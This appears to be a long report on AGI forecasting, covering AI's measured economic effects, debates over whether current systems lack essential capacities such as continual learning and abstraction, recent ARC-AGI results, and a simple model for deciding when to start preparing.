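Pass rates can also understate the effect on jobs. A client may accept a slightly worse logo if it costs a tenth as much, even though that logo would fail on RLI. Mazeika and colleagues add that people whose work calculators took over could move to tasks that calculators couldn't do. An AI that could do all of today's remote work could probably learn many of the new tasks too.

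The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI applies to every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could therefore average 95% on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, and still not meet the definition. This would happen if it failed at most of the tasks in a few of those occupations, or in any of the many other occupations that the definition includes.

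## AI in the wider economy

By November 2026 the best AI model could complete 41% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, but most figures for the US economy look ordinary. If AI could do most people's work and employers were using it widely, output per hour would be growing much faster than usual. Companies would also need fewer people in the jobs AI does well, and a smaller share of income would go to workers.

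In the five years to 2025, US GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year and output per hour by 1.9% (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Neither rate was unusual. Unemployment was still below 5% in the spring of 2026.

### How much work people do with AI

Karger and colleagues estimate that people used AI for 3.35% of working hours in 2024. The median economist they surveyed expected the share to be 10% in 2030. By the measure Todd uses, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI help at the end of 2025. If the 2024 and 2025 figures are comparable, AI use at work grew by 70% in about a year. If it kept rising by 2.35 percentage points a year, the US would reach 10% in late 2027.

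Even so, 5.7% is too little to change national statistics much. If people do a share a of their work with AI and save a share s of the time on it, then

rise in output per hour = 1 / (1 − a × s) − 1

The programmers who returned for METR's second trial took 18% less time with AI. If everyone saved that much on 5.7% of their work, AI would raise output per hour by 1%. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which economists could easily mistake for normal variation.

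Revenue is growing faster but is also still small. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so even if all their customers were American, that revenue would equal only about a third of 1% of GDP.

Strong growth would not prove that AI is useful, because building a data centre can add to GDP before anyone benefits from the AI that runs in it. Five large technology companies made $448 billion of capital investments in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of GDP.

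### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and the report named AI as a possible cause.

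The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, information and business services to late 2022. Even GPT-4, released the following March, had a time horizon of only about four minutes. AI may have kept hiring low since then, but companies were also cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic and streamlining their operations. Output in these sectors kept growing as jobs disappeared, which could result from automation or from cutting staff who had too little to do.

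Chivers (2026) reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that many economists blame high interest rates for rising unemployment among graduates, and suspect that companies cite AI to cover up bad management. The pre-pandemic trend is also a doubtful basis for comparison. Levanon (2026), an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, notes that the working-age population has stopped growing, so an old trend may predict more jobs than there are people to fill them. Population cannot be the whole explanation, since other kinds of work kept expanding. Levanon thinks AI is starting to eliminate office jobs and is one reason for strong productivity growth.

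Karger and colleagues review studies that try to isolate AI's effect on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers, while pay in those occupations rose. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted AI more. This is evidence against AI being the main cause, though employers that had not adopted AI might have hired less because they expected to adopt it. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations had barely changed.

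AI is probably reducing the hiring of young office workers somewhat, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. Even if AI caused the entire gap of 1.5 million jobs, that would be about 0.9% of the US labour force, which is far from AI doing most people's work.

### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, offered the best-known explanation for a delay between capability and economic change in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but, as Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, puts it in slides on the essay, "over decades". They divide the path from a new method to its effects into four steps, each with its own obstacles:

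1. **Developers make a more capable model.** Some abilities require experience of real failures, which takes time to collect.
2. **Companies turn the model into products.** A law firm, for example, needs a reliable research tool, not just a language model, in an illustration from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.
3. **People learn to use the products.** Hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models in the first year, according to a later guide in the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Use rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.
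4. **Organisations and laws adapt.** This often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can see the cost.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how the first two steps can delay each other. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to make mistakes in real use before developers can fix them, but few people want to be the first users.

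Narayanan and Kapoor say that these obstacles will remain however capable AI becomes. They therefore found it odd that their essay gained readers after GPT-5 disappointed people, and they say a breakthrough should not make it lose readers. Fast adoption would be evidence against their view of the economy, particularly in organisations that have to change how they work, but record test scores are not.

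### Why electric factories took decades to pay off

Electricity is a historical example of the lag between a new technology and its productivity gains. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but businesses in 1900 showed little sign that electricity had made them more efficient, according to History News Network. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *What we get wrong about technology* dates the surge in manufacturing productivity to the 1920s, about 30 years after the technology was ready. The lag was therefore about 30 to 40 years, depending on the starting point.

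The economic historian Paul David explained why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked the floors around it and ran all the machines at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor helped little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the work, but that required new buildings, new routines and workers with different skills.

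David (1990) wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* for economists who could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. In the late 1990s, information technology added about 0.65 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth (growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain). This fits well with David's account of a lag between a new technology and its productivity gains, but two examples, electricity and computers, cannot establish how long the lag will be for AI.

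### Reasons to expect a faster spread

Software needs no new buildings, and a company can release a new model to all its customers on the same day. A reader commenting on *AI as Normal Technology* accepted that adoption figures can mislead, since a profession may "use AI" for only a tiny part of its work, but pointed out that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost any before it. Revenue is better evidence than user numbers because customers have to pay, although it does not show whether they have reorganised their work.

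AI might also help to deploy itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI that can do most office work could write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and plan new routines. This would greatly speed up the second and third steps, but it would help less with the fourth, because a regulator or a trade union still has to agree. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, the first being that advanced AI will spread slowly.

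Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI. In 2025 they also thought that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's later findings at Anthropic make that judgement harder to defend, but Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument does not depend on it.

The slow spread of AI is much less reassuring about danger than about jobs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They base their argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society can withstand attacks. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An AI company that automates its own research also does not have to wait for the rest of the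 economy to adopt AI.

### Growth under slow, moderate and rapid progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, and 38 superforecasters to forecast the US economy under three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the ones that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but it counts even if nobody is using it.

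Economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth for 2045 to 2049, and the level that the median respondent thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding under rapid progress.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | 10% chance of more, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
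| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

US growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, so even the rapid forecasts are mostly within historical experience. But growth of 3.5% would still double the economy in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%, the rate economists expect once they allow for all three scenarios. In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about 10 million of the lost jobs. They expected unemployment to reach only 6%, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

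Other forecasts vary far more. Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term, because most tasks exposed to AI have low value or are hard to automate reliably. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks economic growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade.

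### Why rapid AI progress could bring only modest growth

The economists' most common reason was slow and uneven adoption, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that very fast progress could reduce growth by causing unrest or a catastrophe.

Work that AI does not take over also limits growth. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of all work, does it almost for free, and the people it replaces move to the remaining work. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), the same arithmetic that Kwa applied to AI research. If this happens over 20 years,

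extra growth per year = (1 / (1 − f))^(1/20) − 1

| Share of work AI takes over in 20 years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 12 points |
| 99% | 26 points |

Growth near 30% a year therefore requires AI to do almost all work, unless AI also raises growth in other ways, such as by inventing new technology. The economists expect growth to be 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. By the same calculation, that gap implies that AI takes over only about a quarter of work in 20 years, or nearly a third allowing for people who leave the labour force. That is slow for AI that is better than people at most tasks and no more expensive. Anyone who thinks software will spread much faster than electricity did should expect higher growth than these economists do.

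The Marginal Revolution blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) calls the forecasts the best set available for some time. Karger and colleagues are more cautious, noting that respondents may have stayed too close to the past growth rates that the survey displayed prominently. Those who departed from the scenarios usually imagined stronger cognitive AI but weaker robots, so some of the "rapid" forecasts may describe an economy in which people still do most physical work. Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

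In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investor Klement suspects that AI experts gave higher forecasts partly out of self-interest. That may be true, but superforecasters, who have no obvious stake, also expected more growth than economists did in the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about growth within a given scenario for AI progress accounted for 16% of the total variation in economists' forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. These results conflict with the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. However, the 0.3% figure is small partly because the economists in the study thought that even rapid progress would have little effect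 on growth. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress would matter far more among people who expect it to cause 30% growth.

### What the figures reveal about capability

Ordinary growth and employment figures show that AI is not yet doing a large part of the economy's work. They are a poor measure of how much it could do, because with AI helping on about 6% of tasks, even a very capable system would barely affect the totals. They also do not rule out sudden harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expects growth to stay at about 5% a year up to that point.

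The figures will become more informative as use grows. If the share of work done with AI kept growing by 70% a year, it would pass a quarter during 2028. An 18% time saving on that work would add about two percentage points to productivity growth that year, roughly doubling the usual rate. If AI use grew that much and productivity growth did not rise, people would probably be using AI for minor tasks or spending the time they saved on checking its work. If use stopped growing, the cause could be weak AI or slow organisations. To tell which, economists would need to compare companies that had reorganised around AI with similar ones that had not.

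## Theoretical arguments that current systems lack something essential

Some researchers think that even broad test results are weak evidence of how close AI is to human level. People can do thousands of kinds of work because they can cope with situations nobody prepared them for. If current methods cannot give AI that ability, developers can still keep raising its scores by training it for one kind of task after another, but it will keep failing at work that differs from its training, and rising scores will not lead to human-level general AI.

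Nobody can test this objection until someone says which capacity is missing. Critics have mainly proposed four: learning continuously from experience, learning new skills from little experience, predicting how the physical world will behave, and reasoning reliably about cases unlike those in the training data.

### Learning on the job

A model's weights are fixed after training, so it learns nothing lasting from use. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, calls this lack of continual learning a huge problem. Patel spent more than 100 hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. A human assistant might start out worse but, unlike the models, would improve with months of feedback.

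Narayanan and Kapoor attribute AI's small economic effect to slow organisations, while Patel attributes it to limitations of the AI itself. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him as saying that large companies have changed little because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of language models. The post responds that once the technology is ready and someone has worked out how to make AI do a task, the problem stays solved. A company can also copy that solution to every user, which it can't do with an employee's experience.

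Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a more radical version of the objection. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore learn only an approximation, which it has to keep updating, and a fixed model will fail as its surroundings change, however much prior training it had.

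One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, because the same weights store both. Sutton calls this "totally curable". If he is right, current products lack something essential, but developers may be able to add it soon.

Laboratory results give him some support. In June 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described models that write their own training notes and use them to update their own parameters. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* reports that a small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% of them. Commercial systems mostly rely on written notes instead of such updates. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes large collections of text files that software feeds to the model at the right moment,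 and says that Claude's memory often brings up something irrelevant.

Notes may turn out to be enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the optimists' argument that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model might simply take in a record of those six months whenever it works. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, so the record would contain roughly two million words. Video of the employee's screen would take up far more room.

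Patel still thinks AI will have to learn on the job, because of a limit on reinforcement learning that he calls "grindability". Developers need tasks that a computer can check and that many copies of a model can attempt at once under identical conditions. Coding tasks meet both requirements, but buying something from a live website meets only the first, because the site will block a thousand bots and building realistic copies of websites takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this partly explains why AI has improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at programming, although models have also seen less training data on software use. Much other work is even harder to repeat. A salesperson cannot hold the same meeting a thousand times, so an AI that learned from one attempt would have a large advantage.

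Patel (2025) made a weaker argument earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that if AI that learns like a person were close, there would be no point in teaching today's models to use web browsers and spreadsheets one skill at a time. But those skills bring in revenue now, and they may help researchers build AI that learns like a person.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A system can become skilled at chess by playing millions of games. Intelligence, for Chollet, is how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skills. The formula in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* is long, but its core is roughly

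intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [difficulty of the new situations mastered / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

Learning efficiency can be measured as skill divided by experience. Training a system on more data can increase its skill, but it also increases the experience in that ratio. A system trained this way should do badly on new tasks that allow little practice.

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. Teaching a model each professional skill also takes hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The usual reply is that a company trains a model once and spreads the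 cost over billions of uses. Employers care about how quickly the finished model picks up a new task.

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so general knowledge is little help.

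*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced harder puzzles in the same format and confirmed through testing that people could solve them. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the rules, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. A good score requires winning in few actions.

| Test | Earlier scores | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
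|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024); 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best contest entry, 2025); 92.5% (GPT-5.6, July 2026) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026); 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 100% |

The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Chollet called the result from OpenAI's o3 model a "surprising and important step-function increase" in capability (quoted in Willison, 2024). In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the following year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly proposes a solution to one puzzle, gets feedback on where it fails and revises it. In July 2026, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend line would put ARC-AGI-3 scores near the maximum by the end of the year, and they reached that level in about two months.

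### What the jump on ARC-AGI-3 means

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

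TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also mixes scores from two harnesses. But the model improved a great deal too, since the score in the standard harness rose eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%, whereas OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the better harness only tripled the older model's score.

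A person who forgot their own reasoning after every move would also play badly, so it seems fair to count the score with the better harness. The added software is a general short-term memory and contains no hints about the games. Other developers have had similar results. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness because it wants to test every company's model the same way and thinks a future AGI should succeed under those conditions.

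ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and was confident that AI would need more actions than people even when it won. The most important result is that this prediction failed within months. In OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The result does not refute Chollet's theory, because the action count leaves out training. His formula divides by experience, which includes the trillions of tokens a system was trained on. Developers can also train on similar material, as OpenAI did when it trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and adds that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

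Chollet has changed his forecast, though. In 2025 he wrote that large-scale pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*). The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* gives one of his reasons, which is that GPT-4.5 was far larger than earlier models but scored only about 10% on the first ARC test, where people score above 95%. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, and he said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

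He may have been right about the limits of pretraining, but AI kept improving because developers added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 after leading AI research there, thinks language models learn the wrong thing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying shortly before he left that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He wants AI to learn, largely from video, how the world changes:

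next state = f(current state, action)

The "state" is a compressed description that omits details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The system plans by trying out different actions in its internal model and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. A system without such a model should fail at physical work and at plans whose consequences it has not seen described in text.

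Teenagers in Florida must log 50 hours of supervised driving before they get a licence, while companies have spent years training cars to drive. Teenagers can learn so quickly because they already know a great deal about how objects move.

LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each word has a chance e of sending the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of n words stays correct with probability

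(1 − e)ⁿ

One argument is that language models become unreliable over long answers because their errors accumulate. If each word has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing an error, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of staying correct and one of 10,000 words has almost none. METR's time horizon measurements are evidence against this argument, because agents now complete tasks that would take a person many hours and require a great deal of writing. The calculation treats every error as permanent, but newer models often notice and fix their mistakes.

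Astra's games are evidence against another part of the objection. ARC Prize found that Astra used its own compact shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next. This record is a model of an unfamiliar world, and Astra used it to plan. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Astra can also finish *Portal*, a video game that requires 3D spatial reasoning, in a few hours.

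The prediction about physical work has held up better. Games have clear rules, while a plumber deals with rust, awkward spaces and pipes that are not where the plans show them. Recent progress with simulated robots has not yet carried over to these conditions. LeCun's objection therefore matters much more to definitions of AGI that include manual jobs than to those limited to office work.

### Abstraction beyond the training data

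Gary Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but are unreliable on others. By contrast, someone who understands a symbolic rule such as "x + y" can apply it to numbers they have never seen. Marcus therefore wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He predicts that purely neural systems will keep making strange mistakes in unusual cases, however much data they train on.

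In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models. In one experiment, Astra also wrote a maze solver and other programs for a game. These results support Marcus's claim that symbols are useful, but they weaken the case for abandoning language models, since a language model produced the symbols.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a symbolic program with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural system that won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and they report that the combination beat either part alone. Symbolic methods can evidently save a lot of money and computing power, but GPT-6.2's 95.8% suggests that developers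 can get a high score without building them in by hand.

Marcus thinks the key question is how robust Astra's abilities are. He expects many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks, and by September 2026, as far as Marcus knew, no AI had done any of them.

Independent tests give him some support. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra got the same overall score as its predecessor on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and did worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Its rate of confident false answers on one test fell from 92% to 51%, which is still far too high for unsupervised work. Wiblin describes attempts to study messier work by putting AI in charge of a real café and shop, where it has to handle staff,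 suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has tested whether AI finds the abstractions that puzzle designers intended. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, a 2025 paper she co-wrote, some models matched people's accuracy on ARC-style puzzles. But when asked for the rule behind each answer, the models gave rules based on superficial features more often than people did. Such a rule can fit every example in a puzzle and still fail on a slightly different puzzle, which would explain why models that score well also make odd errors. The models tested are now more than a year old.

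Mitchell also has a broader argument, according to Voss (2026) in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. She thinks human intelligence is inseparable from emotions, desires and a sense of self, so improvements at narrow tasks will not add up to it. This may be true of human intelligence, but it is hard to use in a forecast because it does not identify a job that AI without emotions could not do.

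### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In a 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour, however good the method or the data. "Feasibly" here means that the time required does not explode as situations become more complex. If a situation has 900 features, a method that takes 900³ steps needs about 730 million, which a computer can do in seconds. A method that takes 2⁹⁰⁰ steps needs more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

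The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose an engineer has a feasible method that takes examples of what people do in various situations and produces a program of limited size. The program only has to behave as a person might noticeably more often than chance would.
2. Give the method a set of data of one of two kinds. Either some short program predicts the data perfectly, or no program of reasonable size does better than guessing.
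3. Test the resulting program on fresh data. If it beats chance, the data must be of the predictable kind. If it doesn't, they must be of the other kind. The engineer's method can therefore tell the two kinds apart quickly.
4. Computer scientists have proved that telling them apart is at least as hard as a famous class of problems, called NP, that almost all of them believe no fast method can solve in every case.
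5. If that belief is right, the engineer's method cannot exist.

In a reply also from 2024, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects to an assumption behind the second step. The proof needs a method that works on any data a short program could generate, including data designed to be as confusing as possible, but an AI company's method only has to work on data about human behaviour, which may have far more helpful structure.

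Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. They would also have to account for how each learning method finds some patterns more easily than others, and how developers choose methods to suit their data.

His objection seems decisive against using the theorem to forecast AI. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also one of these problems that are very hard in general, yet delivery companies find good routes every day. The theorem's standard is also low, and language models already predict what people will write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues regard existing systems as "decoys" that only look human-like, but under most definitions a system that can do most paid work would count as AGI even if it were a decoy.

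### Doing human work without human methods

The objections assume that AI needs the same capacities as people, or good substitutes for them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "an alien mind" that developers grow more than design. An AI might do an accountant's work without learning it as an accountant does. Its developer could train it on more tax returns than any person could read in a lifetime, then give every customer a copy. Such an AI could be cheap to use even though it learned very inefficiently.

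This approach works best for common jobs. Suppose preparing a model for one occupation costs $3 million in experts' time and computing. That is $3 per worker in an occupation with a million workers, but $60,000 per worker in one with 50, where employers may never recover the cost. If AI continues to learn slowly, it could therefore take over most working hours while leaving thousands of small occupations to people. AI might then meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work, decades before it meets one that covers every occupation.

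Many jobs also change with each new client, product or regulation, so some of the training would have to be repeated. Systems that learned better during a task would need less retraining, and Astra's success with unfamiliar games suggests that this ability is improving quickly. Nobody has yet shown that it extends to learning a new employer's habits and unwritten rules.

Developers have repeatedly got around limits that critics identified. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, summarises an international panel's report, which found that building ever larger models was running into shortages of data and compute. Developers responded by having models use more computation to reason about each problem. The mathematics results of 2026 also make it harder to argue that AI can only recombine known answers. This record gives reason to doubt that any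 particular gap is permanent, but critics can fairly reply that people are more likely to notice gaps once they have closed.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Some researchers think that current AI systems lack no essential capacity. In a February 2026 Comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all at the University of California San Diego, argued that current AI already has general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the university, connects their argument to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass as human in a written conversation. AI can now do this, along with many other things that require intelligence in people, and the best systems are not limited to one subject.

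*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable. General intelligence can describe any system that handles many kinds of problem, even if it handles a lot of them badly, while AGI usually also implies a level of performance. Other critics object to comparing people and machines by their output alone. The idea of intelligence came from human minds, which nobody fully understands, whereas engineers built language models to predict text. That difference may matter to philosophers, but an employer deciding whether to hire a person or use AI will care mainly about the output.

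Business leaders have made similar claims with less argument. Days after Greg Brockman hinted that Astra might be AGI, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", and Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* sides partly with Huang and accuses Marcus of changing his criteria for AGI. Marcus had helped write the Hendrycks definition, but now points to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

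Calling current systems AGI is reasonable under a definition that requires breadth and some competence. But they fail at most freelance projects, so they do not meet definitions that require matching people at nearly all work.

### Not there yet, cannot get there, or decades away

People who doubt that AGI is near often conflate three claims. The most modest is that current systems are not at human level. Supporting it requires a definition of human level and a fair test on which AI falls short. The evidence for this claim is strong if the definition covers nearly all work.

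A second claim is that current methods cannot reach human level. Its supporters have to name a capacity these methods lack, explain why more training, better tools and modest changes to the methods will not supply it, and make predictions that hold up. The objections about continual learning and robust abstraction are the best candidates today, because both predict that AI will struggle with long, messy jobs, and it still does. Most researchers in the AAAI survey endorsed something close to this claim when they doubted that scaling was enough. But what counts as "current methods" keeps changing, and the methods of 2026 include reasoning and memory systems that hardly existed in 2023.

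The third claim, that AGI is decades away, requires an estimate of how long the missing ideas will take to find. Suppose the field finds one idea of the necessary size every ten years on average, at random, and has to find them one after another. The chance of having all of them is then:

| Ideas still missing | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
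| 2 | 9% | 26% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 2% | 14% |

If AI or more researchers doubled the rate of discovery, the table's 20-year column would apply to 10 years. A long wait is therefore likely if several separate ideas are missing, but not if only one is. Nobody knows how many are missing, and the table leaves out the time needed to turn an idea into a working system. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions about timelines.

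Several prominent critics accept the second claim, or something close to it, but not the third. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were difficult but tractable. Patel described himself that December as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He thinks today's models lack the ability to learn on the job, and he expects very fast change once someone builds AI that can, because it would be far more valuable than current models.

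## The reasoning for and against starting early

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ by decades, and may keep differing until it does. Governments, companies and researchers still have to decide whether to start preparing now or later. The right choice depends on when human-level AI arrives, how long preparation takes, what it costs, how much it would help, and how much harm an unprepared society would suffer.

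### A worked example

Suppose a government wants an agency that can test advanced AI systems. Building it takes five years, and the government can start now or in five years' time. If AGI arrives before year 5, neither choice helps, because the agency won't be ready. If it arrives after year 10, both choices help equally. Starting now makes a difference only if AGI arrives between years 5 and 10, so it pays if

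p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance of arrival in those years, L is the loss without the agency, r is the share of that loss the agency would prevent, and c is the extra cost of starting now.

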